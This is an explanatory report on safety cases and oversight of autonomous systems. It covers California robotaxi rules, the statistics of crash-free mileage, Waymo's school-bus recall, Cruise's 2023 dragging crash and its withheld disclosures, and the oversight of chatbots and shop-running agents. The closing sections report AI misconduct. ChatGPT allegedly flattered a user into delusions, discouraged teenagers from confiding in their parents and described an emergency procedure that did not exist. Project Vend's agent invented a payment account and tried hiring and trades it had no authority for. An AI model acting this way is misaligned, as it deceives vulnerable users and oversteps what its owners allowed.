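Nine of the 14 elements concern people, and five of those concern mainly the company's own staff. The rule is also strictest about staff. It prescribes contents for only four elements: the safety management system, remote operations, incident response and post-crash response. For the others, it either suggests what a description "may" include or leaves the contents open.

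Under remote operations, the company must explain what triggers a request for help, what the assistant sees, how long responses take and how it trains the staff. It must also give the average and maximum delay on the data link. The list does not include how many vehicles each assistant covers or how often assistants are wrong. A company could therefore give the full description the rule requires without the figures that would show whether its assistants are reliable.

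Companies and campaigners disputed how broad the rule should be. Covington reports that some commenters objected that it goes beyond the industry's usual definitions, such as the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products whose main author was Koopman. The California DMV rejected the objection. It says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single standard covers automated driving, so each company must explain which standards and methods it used. It took the 14 elements from best practice published by an industry consortium, which makes it harder to argue that they are excessive. CalBike had asked for a wider definition of the safety case in its *Comments on Draft Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024), arguing that the rules should reflect the particular vulnerability of people who walk or cycle.

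The DMV did reduce the amount of evidence a company must submit. A company must describe how its evidence supports the argument, but does not have to hand over all of it. The department also deleted "completed" from the definition of a safety case, because a company has to keep refining its case for as long as the system is in use. Both changes make sense if the aim is to avoid another Nimrod, where a large volume of documents hid unfinished work. But they also make the assessor's job harder, since a company chooses what to describe.

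The rule is rather vague about who assesses the safety case and what risk is acceptable. The DMV may consult outside experts, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained that the agency had not published criteria for choosing them. Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk" either. One member of the public suggested requiring a public hearing after more than three accidents. The DMV rejected this as rigid and said it would judge the system as a whole. A fixed count would be crude, because three accidents mean something different in a fleet of ten cars than in a fleet of 4,000. But judging the whole system requires staff or experts who can interpret the statistics.

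### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company wants to show that some event, such as a fatal crash, happens less than once in every N miles. If it happened exactly once per N miles on average, independently each time, the chance of driving m miles without one would be e^(−m/N). The company can rule out that rate with 95% confidence once the chance of such a lucky run has fallen to 5%:

e^(−m/N) = 0.05, so m = N × ln 20 ≈ 3N

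The company therefore needs about 3N miles without an event. The 300 test flights in the drone example follow the same rule. If one event occurs, the company needs about 4.7N miles, and if two occur, about 6.3N.

For rare harms, these distances are very long. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years.

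California's minimum distances are much smaller. A car needs 100,000 test miles, and a heavy truck a million, before a company can carry the public. If the car has no crashes in its 100,000 miles, the company has shown only that it crashes less than about once every 33,000 miles. American drivers have very roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Aurora told the DMV that mileage is an unreliable sign of safety and that the safety case is better evidence. The department kept the minimum because it wants companies to have enough experience of real conditions. Aurora is right about the statistics, but test miles are still useful because they reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate.

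The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, but a software update can suddenly change it. A company that restarted its count with every release would never finish, and most releases leave most of the driving unchanged, so the owner of the safety case has to judge which old evidence still applies. For example, evidence about braking distances probably still applies after a change to the route planner, but evidence about how the car predicts other drivers' behaviour does not apply after a change to the prediction software. The company can then rerun the affected tests and release the software to a few cars first, but it will have much less road evidence about the new behaviour than its total mileage suggests.

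Miles may also be the wrong unit. A car can drive thousands of miles at night and in the summer holidays without meeting a school bus that is loading children, so for the claim about school buses, N should be the number of such buses the car meets.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's recall of December 2025 shows how a software update can make old evidence misleading. The software already had features to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how it predicted what others on the road would do. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The fault appeared only when the unchanged features used the new predictions, so more than 100 million miles on earlier software could not have revealed it.

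According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the company released the software widely in mid-September. On September 22, its monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm went in. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On October 30, a Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between November 5 and 17. On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

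Waymo did much of what a safety case is supposed to make a company do. It had an indicator, noticed that it was rising, traced the cause and sent the decision to a senior body. But the full repair came eight weeks after the first known event, and the cars kept encountering school buses during that time.

Waymo then had to show that the fix worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent software changes were sufficient and refused requests from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools. When it announced the recall on December 5, the first cars had had the fix for a month, and the whole fleet for less than three weeks. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the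 number were 3,000, the cars would have met fewer than 8,000 buses since the whole fleet got the fix. Even with no illegal passes, that would have shown only that the cars pass illegally less than once in about 2,600 buses. To show a rate below one in 10,000, Waymo would have needed 30,000 buses without an illegal pass, which would take ten school weeks.

Waymo could also have replayed the recorded failures through the new software, which would be strong evidence that it had fixed this fault, but not that the fault was the only reason the cars passed buses. In Austin in January 2026, a car that had stopped correctly drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. In the example branch, the recall repaired the third sub-claim, about staying stopped, but the January case showed that the fourth, about remote assistants, was false. Austin's school district had recorded 23 illegal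 passes by late January and said they had continued after the recall. Waymo's figure of 12 citations was lower partly because it covered only those it attributed to the software fault, up to November 14. Both figures are useful, but the district's is the better test of the main claim, because a car that doesn't wait endangers children whatever the cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. The agency has not found that the fix failed, but will assess whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety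 violations* (2026).

This reply may be better evidence than it looks. There were about 24 school weeks from March to early November. At 3,000 buses a week, that is 72,000 buses, enough to show a rate below one in 24,000 if every illegal pass led to a citation. But some passes go uncited, because a camera or police officer has to see the car, and many school districts may have neither at a given stop. Quite possibly both sides are right, and the first fix was inadequate but later changes worked.

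Outsiders cannot check Waymo's claim that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, because they lack the two numbers needed to calculate an incident rate. NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to the small news site Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and Waymo has not published a precise number of school buses its cars meet. Blad cites an estimate, based on surveys by state school transport directors, that American drivers pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year. That total cannot be usefully compared with Waymo's until each is divided by the number of buses met.

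### Using AI to find the hazards

Frequent software releases require a lot of safety analysis, and AI can draft a list of hazards in minutes. Siddique reports that some suppliers claim AI tools cut certification work by 60 to 80%, but argues that the usual way of using these tools makes the analysis worse. Siddique's example is a company that builds humanoid robots to care for elderly people at home.

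The research Siddique reviews found AI useful but unreliable. In one test, 64% of a language model's answers about hazards contained useful information. In another, four leading models used a standard method for finding hazards in industrial processes, and only 19 to 37% of the scenarios they produced made sense. In a third test, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. These studies date from 2023 to 2025, and the models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

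Siddique's main argument applies even when the model makes no mistakes. An engineer who starts from an AI's list tends to think within its categories, spends most of the time checking what is on it, and doubts any hazard that the AI did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes then allow less time for the work. These effects compound, so together they can do a lot of damage. Engineers can then make the same error of omission as drivers, producing a list that lacks an important hazard even though everything on it is correct.

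Siddique gives illustrative numbers for this. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. When they work together, a narrower frame leaves the engineer able to see 80% of the remaining possibilities, only 30% of the effort goes into looking for new hazards, the engineer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI lacks, and managers cut the time to 60%. Multiplying the engineer's 85% by these four factors gives about 9%, the share of the AI's missed hazards that the engineer now finds. Together they find 65% + 35% × 9%, or about 68% of the hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone.

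The paper compares this with three other ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| Engineer reviews the AI's list | 68% |
| AI only formats and cross-checks documents | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineer makes a list first, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

Nobody has measured these percentages in real safety work, as Siddique acknowledges, and some of the comparisons differ in how many engineers there are or how much time they have. The 88% comes from three engineers, who by the same formula would find almost exactly as much without the AI. The 90% assumes that the engineer who works first has all the time needed. If managers cut that engineer's time to 60% as well, the formula gives about 67%, no better than reviewing the AI's list. The model is therefore stronger evidence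 for protecting engineers' time than for any particular order of work.

Better AI could reverse the conclusion. Siddique says that reviewing the AI's list is at least as good as working alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards. The paper's formula gives about 84% with the same numbers. Today's models may well pass either figure on some tasks, but a company would struggle to prove it, because nobody has a complete list of a new system's hazards to score the AI against. The company could test the AI on older systems whose accidents are well known, though the accident reports may have been in the model's training data.

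Siddique thinks AI is good at the parts of this work that involve standards and documents. He would not ban it, but proposes assessing how people and AI work together, in addition to testing the tool. An independent assessor would then ask how the team produced each analysis, what evidence there is that the AI was good enough for it, and which hazards people identified before seeing the AI's list. The assessor has to ask because a hazard table that one team spent weeks thinking through can look identical to one that another team approved in an afternoon.

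## Who manages the risk from day to day, and who can stop the system?

A team will miss some hazards of a new service, however carefully it lists them, and the company will first learn about those from reports once the service is operating. Its safety management system should specify in advance who receives these reports, who can restrict the service the same day, and who may lift the restriction later.

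### One hazard, from report to return

Suppose a firefighter calls a robotaxi company at 9 p.m. to complain that one of its cars has driven over a fire hose. The example is invented, but most of the steps for handling it come from Rudin and colleagues, who adapted them from how organisations respond to cyberattacks.

The remote agent who answers the call records it and passes it to a triage team, which judges how serious each report is and sends it to the right people. Reports also come from passengers, staff and the cars, and Rudin and colleagues recommend sending all of them through one team. Otherwise customer support, the remote agents and the engineers might each receive one report of the same fault and treat it as a one-off.

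The triage team deals with the most serious reports first. It also looks for precursors, which are signs that an incident may happen. If a car braked late for a fire hose the week before, that was a precursor, but no firefighter would have called about it, so somebody has to search the cars' records for such events.

The operations manager on duty then closes the streets around the fire to the fleet and might also keep the cars away from every active fire until further notice. Rudin and colleagues expect managers on shift to take immediate measures like these themselves. Senior executives may need to approve keeping the fleet off the road for longer. In a serious incident, a single incident commander directs everyone involved.

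The restriction gives engineers time to find the cause. If the software mistook the hose for a painted line, the owner of the safety case has to decide which other claims are in doubt, such as the claim that the cars recognise fallen cables. The head of engineering chooses the repair. Somebody outside the engineering team should test the repair by replaying the recorded event through the new software and driving at real hoses on a test track.

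Managers are under the most pressure when they decide whether to return to normal service, because by then the restriction is costing money and nobody has complained for a while. The person who lifts the restriction should not be the one who wrote the fix, or one whose targets depend on the number of rides. The company can lift it in one district first and count any repeats of the problem. Afterwards the people involved review what happened and update the written procedure for the next shift.

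### What a stop can cover

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt or restrict a system without first asking permission. A company needs this authority at several scales, and each kind of stop can itself cause harm.

| What stops | Who can order it | How the stop can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | The software, remote staff, or first responders at the scene | It blocks a lane or an ambulance, or the car hits someone while pulling over |
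| One area | The operations manager, or emergency officials in California | Riders lose their way home, and cars crowd the streets nearby |
| One software version | A senior safety committee, or the federal regulator through a recall | Going back to the previous version brings back its faults |
| The whole fleet | The chief executive, or the state regulator within its state | Hundreds of cars may need somewhere safe to stop at once |

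The harm depends partly on how the company stops the fleet. If every car stops where it is, the fleet could jam a city, as happened in San Francisco when cars waited at traffic lights that were out. If the cars finish their trips, accept no new ones and return to the depot, the streets clear, but cars with a dangerous fault stay on the road for up to an hour or so. A manager who has to choose between these options under pressure needs to have thought about them beforehand.

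A regulator can also shrink a service without closing it. In August 2023, after a crash, California told the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet immediately, according to a press report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). Under its current rules, the California DMV can also limit a company's hours or require a person in the car. It can impose any of its restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company gets the restriction lifted by sending data on how it has dealt with the cause.

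### Two minutes to clear an area

Since July 2026, robotaxi companies in California have had to certify that they can respond quickly when an emergency official closes an area. The official sends an electronic message, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The official decides how long the closure lasts. The deadline is a good test of whether the people on duty have both the authority and the tools to move cars.

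Two minutes is too short to wake a manager, so the employee who receives the message needs both the authority to act on it and a tool to change the fleet's map without an engineer. A company could find out whether either is missing by sending itself a practice message at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Software could pass the direction on automatically, but the company would still need a way to detect a forged message.

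The rule only requires the company to direct its cars to leave or stay out of a zone by the deadline, although the California DMV announced that cars inside must leave and that no more may enter. According to its statement of reasons, the department narrowed the wording to match state law after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. The narrower duty is fair to a company whose car is stuck behind a fire engine, but it also lets a company meet the deadline while its car is still blocking a hydrant.

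The rules require another kind of stop authority for that situation. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. Several companies say their software can reject advice from remote staff, so they will have to make sure it does not reject these instructions.

### Ten measures for an operations centre

Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures of how well an operations centre works, two of which cover closed areas.

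| Measure | What the centre records |
|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle response time | How long a car that stops unexpectedly in the road stays there |
| Vehicle recovery events | Times a local crew has to go out to a car |
| Emergency responder disruptions | Times responders change their route or work because of a car |
| Remote assist-involved collisions | Crashes with a remote assistant involved immediately beforehand |
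| Forced minimal risk manoeuvres | Times remote staff make a car stop safely |
| Avoidance area implementation time | Time from notice until the closure reaches the fleet |
| Avoidance area violations | Cars that enter a closed area |
| Repeated incidents | Further incidents from a fault the company already knew about |
| Operations centre downtime | Time when the centre's functions are unavailable |
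| Fleet downtime | Time when the fleet is out of service |

They want companies to divide the counts by miles driven, fleet size or something similar, and to keep track of software releases, because an average that mixes two releases can hide that the newer one is worse.

Their list leaves out how often cars request help, a figure outsiders often ask for. They give the example of a van blocking a two-lane road, where a car must cross a double yellow line to get past. One company might require a remote assistant's permission for this, while another with identical cars might let the software decide. The first company would record far more requests and might well be safer. This fits Koopman's warning against treating a low number of requests as a sign of success.

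The list has two weaknesses. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would not count as a remote assist-involved collision, because there was no crash. A centre should count wrong answers whether or not they lead to a crash. Counting fleet downtime against a manager also gives the manager a reason not to stop the fleet. A company could avoid this by recording precautionary stops separately and not counting them against anybody.

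### What the Cruise car did

In October 2023 a serious accident tested Cruise's arrangements at every level. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard. The Nissan's driver fled.

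The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time. The software checked whether she or the Nissan would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. When the Nissan hit her, she landed about 21 feet in front of the robotaxi. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the car started to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman thinks this is a weak defence for an industry that promises cars that react faster than humans.

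The car stopped, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later with the woman underneath. Its software had misread the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of staying put. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour and stopped only because it detected a problem with a wheel. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Exponent compared the car less favorably with a human here, concluding that an alert driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

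Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and it came to rest after 8.8 seconds. They had perhaps four seconds to understand the scene and intervene, which is far too little. Only the car's designers could have prevented the dragging, by making the car stay where it was after a collision until a person had checked the scene, as Koopman recommends. He also suspects that public anger over Cruise cars blocking traffic had pushed the designers to make the cars move again quickly.

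### What staff and executives knew

The people closest to the accident seem to have understood it first, but what they knew was slow to reach others. According to notes that a Cruise employee took the following week, one remote operator had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported that the inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, partly because neither operator gave it an interview. Koopman found no sign that Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did.

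Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor, relying on the remote team's description, and took two hours to raise it to the most serious grade. Meanwhile, a contractor at the scene had photographed blood on the road two or three car lengths from where the car stopped, and the pictures were in the incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity used data from the remote centre that had been available for six hours to work out that the car had moved with the woman under it, and told the 77 people in the company's emergency chat.

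Cruise's playbook for such events named an incident commander and set out each team's work. At least one employee told the inquiry that staff had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined the emergency chat that night and the next day, but senior staff focused on news reports that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision.

By the end of a 6 a.m. meeting, senior leaders knew about the dragging. They decided not to correct the company's public statement, and press officers kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

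At 12:40 p.m. the engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

That record was weak evidence. Cruise had driven just over five million miles, and this was its first injury to a pedestrian. One injury in that distance shows, with 95% confidence, only that such injuries happen less often than about once every 1.1 million miles. The record was also irrelevant to the engineers' worry, which was what the car does after it hits a person. In the one case they had, the car had driven on.

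Cruise could also have avoided some of the drawbacks of a full grounding by restricting its service to quieter streets or putting safety drivers back in the cars. Koopman, who argues for pausing the fleet after any major event, thinks a pause would also have given the company more credibility with regulators.

### What regulators were told

On October 3 Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and wait for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in all three meetings from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The inquiry found that they "remained silent" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). Yet they knew that it mattered, and in notes from preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel calls the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly".

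In the company's favour, the city's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video without trouble that day and discussed the dragging, and NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting. But Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, one day and ten days after the accident, both left out the dragging.

Cruise's cars stayed on California's roads for three weeks after the engineers asked about grounding them, until the DMV suspended the company's permits on October 24. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. Koopman cites press reports that Cruise paid the injured woman more than $8 million.

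The inquiry found no proof that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and called the suspension self-inflicted. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise accepted these conclusions and that the US Justice Department was investigating.

The finding about intent deserves caution. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

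The inquiry's mandate also excluded the safety of the cars and of Cruise's operations, so the inquiry does much more to explain the failure to inform regulators than the failure to stop the cars.

### Above the operations floor

At Cruise, the safety staff could ask for a stop, but the two executives who ran the business decided whether to make one. A company can assign this decision differently. Cruise appointed its first permanent chief safety officer in February 2024.

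A chief safety officer runs the safety management system and answers for whether it works. The officer's position is weak if they report to the head of operations, whose success depends on keeping cars on the road. An independent safety function is a team that checks the engineers' and operators' work without sharing their targets. The board decides how much risk the company will accept, makes sure bad news reaches it, and can replace a chief executive who ignores that news, but it does not manage incidents.

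The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, divides duties in a similar way. The code is for developers of AI models such as those behind chatbots, and this part applies to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The table matches its four duties with the nearest jobs in a robotaxi company.

| Duty | Who holds it under the code | Nearest robotaxi job |
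|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company handles risk | A board committee or another independent body | Board safety committee |
| Owning the risk, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products | Heads of engineering and operations |
| Supporting and monitoring the owners' work | An executive who does not run research or products | Chief safety officer |
| Assuring the board that the process is adequate | Head of internal audit, with outside auditors as needed | Audit team and outside assessor |

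The code's most useful rule keeps the supporting executive out of research and product development. But this executive's role is to support and monitor, and the code does not give them the power to halt a model's release. A company could therefore follow the code and still repeat what happened at Cruise's meeting, where the people who owned the risk heard the safety team's question and said no.

One remedy is to let the chief safety officer ground the fleet without anyone else's approval, and to require that officer's agreement, or a vote of the board, to restart it. An officer who is not responsible for running the service may stop it too readily, and stops do harm, but the company would notice this within weeks and could change the arrangement. If the fleet is stopped too rarely, the company may not find out until somebody is badly hurt.

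### Writing down who is responsible

Researchers at the University of York have a method for finding gaps in such arrangements before an accident. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, build a model out of statements of one form:

Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)

The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks the ones attributed to an AI. The method also separates four meanings of "responsible":

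- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job.
- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about.
- Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment.
- Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise.

A person, company or system can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. Cruise's software caused the dragging, but the company paid the compensation. Somebody can also fail in a duty without causing harm, as Cruise's staff did if it was their job to call an ambulance, because a bystander had already called one.

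Reviewers then check the statements for faults such as a duty that nobody holds, that two people hold, or that its holder doesn't know about. Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the fatal Uber crash in Tempe and on an AI that predicts complications of diabetes. They did not model the Cruise accident, but there is plenty of material in the record for such an analysis.

| Statement | What happened | Likely fault |
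|---|---|---|
| Remote team is responsible for calling the emergency services | There is no sign that it did | Duty not assigned |
| Remote team is responsible for reporting the car's movement | The crisis team found out from data six hours later | Duty not communicated |
| Incident team is responsible for grading the crash | It took two hours to reach the right grade | Duty done late |
| Paralegal is responsible for the first report to NHTSA | Two senior colleagues approved a draft that left out the dragging | Duty duplicated |

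The paralegal's case also illustrates what Ryan and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call a liability sink, a person who absorbs the blame for something they did not create and may not have understood. The inquiry noted that the paralegal had drafted and filed the report with "little oversight". Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had approved the draft, and both were better placed to notice the omission. After the Tempe crash, the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which had removed the second operator.

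Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody could write down every decision that affects a system's safety, so their models cover only the most important relationships. Even a complete model would not be enough. Cruise's playbook set out who should do what, but the staff abandoned it on the night they needed it. Koopman recommends regular practice for this reason, and Rudin and colleagues suggest exercises in which staff talk through an invented emergency. For example, trainers could give one remote agent information that nobody else has, then time how long it takes to reach a person who can stop the fleet.

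## What changes when the AI acts on people through conversation and transactions?

Taking a robotaxi fleet off the road ends the danger from its driving, but switching off a chatbot or sales agent does not undo the effects of what it has already told people. Switching it off can also hurt people who rely on it. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion. The company restored the model for paying customers within days.

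### Harm that builds up slowly

Most jobs in a robotaxi operation start with an event, such as a request from a car or a call from a firefighter, but a conversation can do serious damage without producing one. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. Over several weeks it told him that he had broken modern cryptography and that a security agency was probably watching him. Whenever Brooks asked whether this was real, ChatGPT assured him that it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

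Many of those messages would have looked like excessive politeness if read individually. Seeing the harm would have required a reviewer to read weeks of conversation, or software to score the whole history. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a sample of short exchanges would miss the conversations where the danger is greatest.

Koopman's six roles help only partly here. A decider waits for the system to send a question, and ChatGPT never sent one. A supervisor could have followed Brooks's conversations, but no company could do that for hundreds of millions of users. A responder could have helped him if anybody had raised the alarm.

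The limits on a conversational agent are also harder to write down than a list of streets and speeds. A spending cap is easy, because the payment software can refuse anything above it. Legal duties are harder, since an illegal deal may fall well under the cap. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Social rules are harder still because they depend on the listener. Cheerful agreement that is harmless to someone planning a birthday party can be dangerous for someone losing touch with reality.

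### Five jobs

This work has no standard list of jobs, but the five in the table come up repeatedly, under various names, in companies' own accounts, in the lawsuits against OpenAI and in government guidance.

| Job | Main duty | Skill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Answers for one agent, including its purpose, permissions and budget | Judging which actions the agent must not take alone |
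| Conversation reviewer | Reads flagged and sampled conversations | Telling fiction, jokes and venting from real intent, and seeing a pattern across weeks |
| Clinical or child-safety specialist | Sets the thresholds for concern and advises on hard cases | Assessing suicide risk, psychosis or grooming from text alone |
| Escalation handler | Takes over from the agent, or contacts a parent, an ambulance or the police | Deciding quickly on thin evidence, within the law where the user lives |
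| Manager of an agent team | Oversees agents that share work | Tracing an error through shared records and isolating the agents it has reached |

Each agent needs its own owner because different departments may launch agents without telling each other, and the employee who set one up may leave while it keeps running. The owner needs the power to withdraw a permission the same day, or the role is only nominal.

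Specialists can work before an AI system launches, while it is running, or both. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 to refine how its models respond in sensitive conversations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. This improves the answers that millions of people get, but it does not provide an on-duty clinician for reviewers to consult when they are unsure about a particular user.

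Reviewers may also spend whole days reading about suicide and violence, a strain that remote driving assistants don't face. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. A company that sets breaks and shifts only by the length of the queue will probably lose its best reviewers, or keep them after they have become numb to what they read.

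### A shop run by a model

The best-documented commercial agent is from *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

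In the first phase, in spring 2025, the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the model ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its worst loss came from selling tungsten cubes, which customers had asked for as a joke, for less than it had paid. It also gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers qualified for the staff discount, the model said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

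A human shop assistant would normally remember being corrected, but this model relapsed after being corrected in conversation. The owner had to put the correction into its instructions or tools instead.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed the agent's tools and procedures. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and could take payment before placing an order. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before quoting either.

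Adding an AI manager helped much less. Anthropic installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its manager. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

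People still had to step in, and each time they needed a different kind of knowledge.

| What the agents did | What a person knew |
|---|---|
| Prepared to fix a price for onions to be bought months later | A 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures |
| Offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge | The agent had no authority to hire, and the wage was below California's minimum |
| Announced that an employee had won election as chief executive | Nobody had shown any evidence of the votes |

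A spending cap would not have stopped any of these mistakes. The shop's oversight relied partly on luck, because a colleague happened to know about the onion law. A company that let an agent negotiate with the public would need someone with legal knowledge to see unusual contracts before they became binding.

Many of Anthropic's staff tried to trick the agent for fun, which exposed faults quickly but makes its error rate a poor guide to how it would perform in an ordinary shop. Wall Street Journal reporters later tested it too and found ways to get things for free.

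### When the agent is the boss

Andon Labs has since let agents manage human workers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a shop whose agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them, but also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes a café whose agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. They now keep a "Hall of Shame" shelf of its stranger purchases.

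The baristas review the agent's work, though that isn't officially their job. They catch errors because they can see the kitchen, but reporting them means correcting their own manager, which many employees would hesitate to do. The San Francisco staff are better placed than most because Andon Labs employs them directly and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). An owner who wants workers to report an agent's mistakes should make sure the agent cannot cut their hours in return.

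### What the states say went undetected

At least eleven US states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. Florida was the first, eight others followed on October 14, and Texas and California sued separately. The eight complaints were coordinated and contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

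Much of the dispute over detection concerns who is using the product. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check a user's age, and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. Parents can receive alerts only if they and the child have linked their accounts, which is optional, and then only in "limited situations". Arizona alleges that ChatGPT has sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. That would be particularly serious because the people most likely to notice a teenager's distress would not hear about it.

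The Florida complaint's most specific allegation about escalation concerns Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him it would report him to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, but then did not report him. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the allegation is true, the chatbot described an emergency procedure that the company did not have. A reviewer could have found this fault by asking the chatbot what it would do in an emergency and comparing the answer with company policy.

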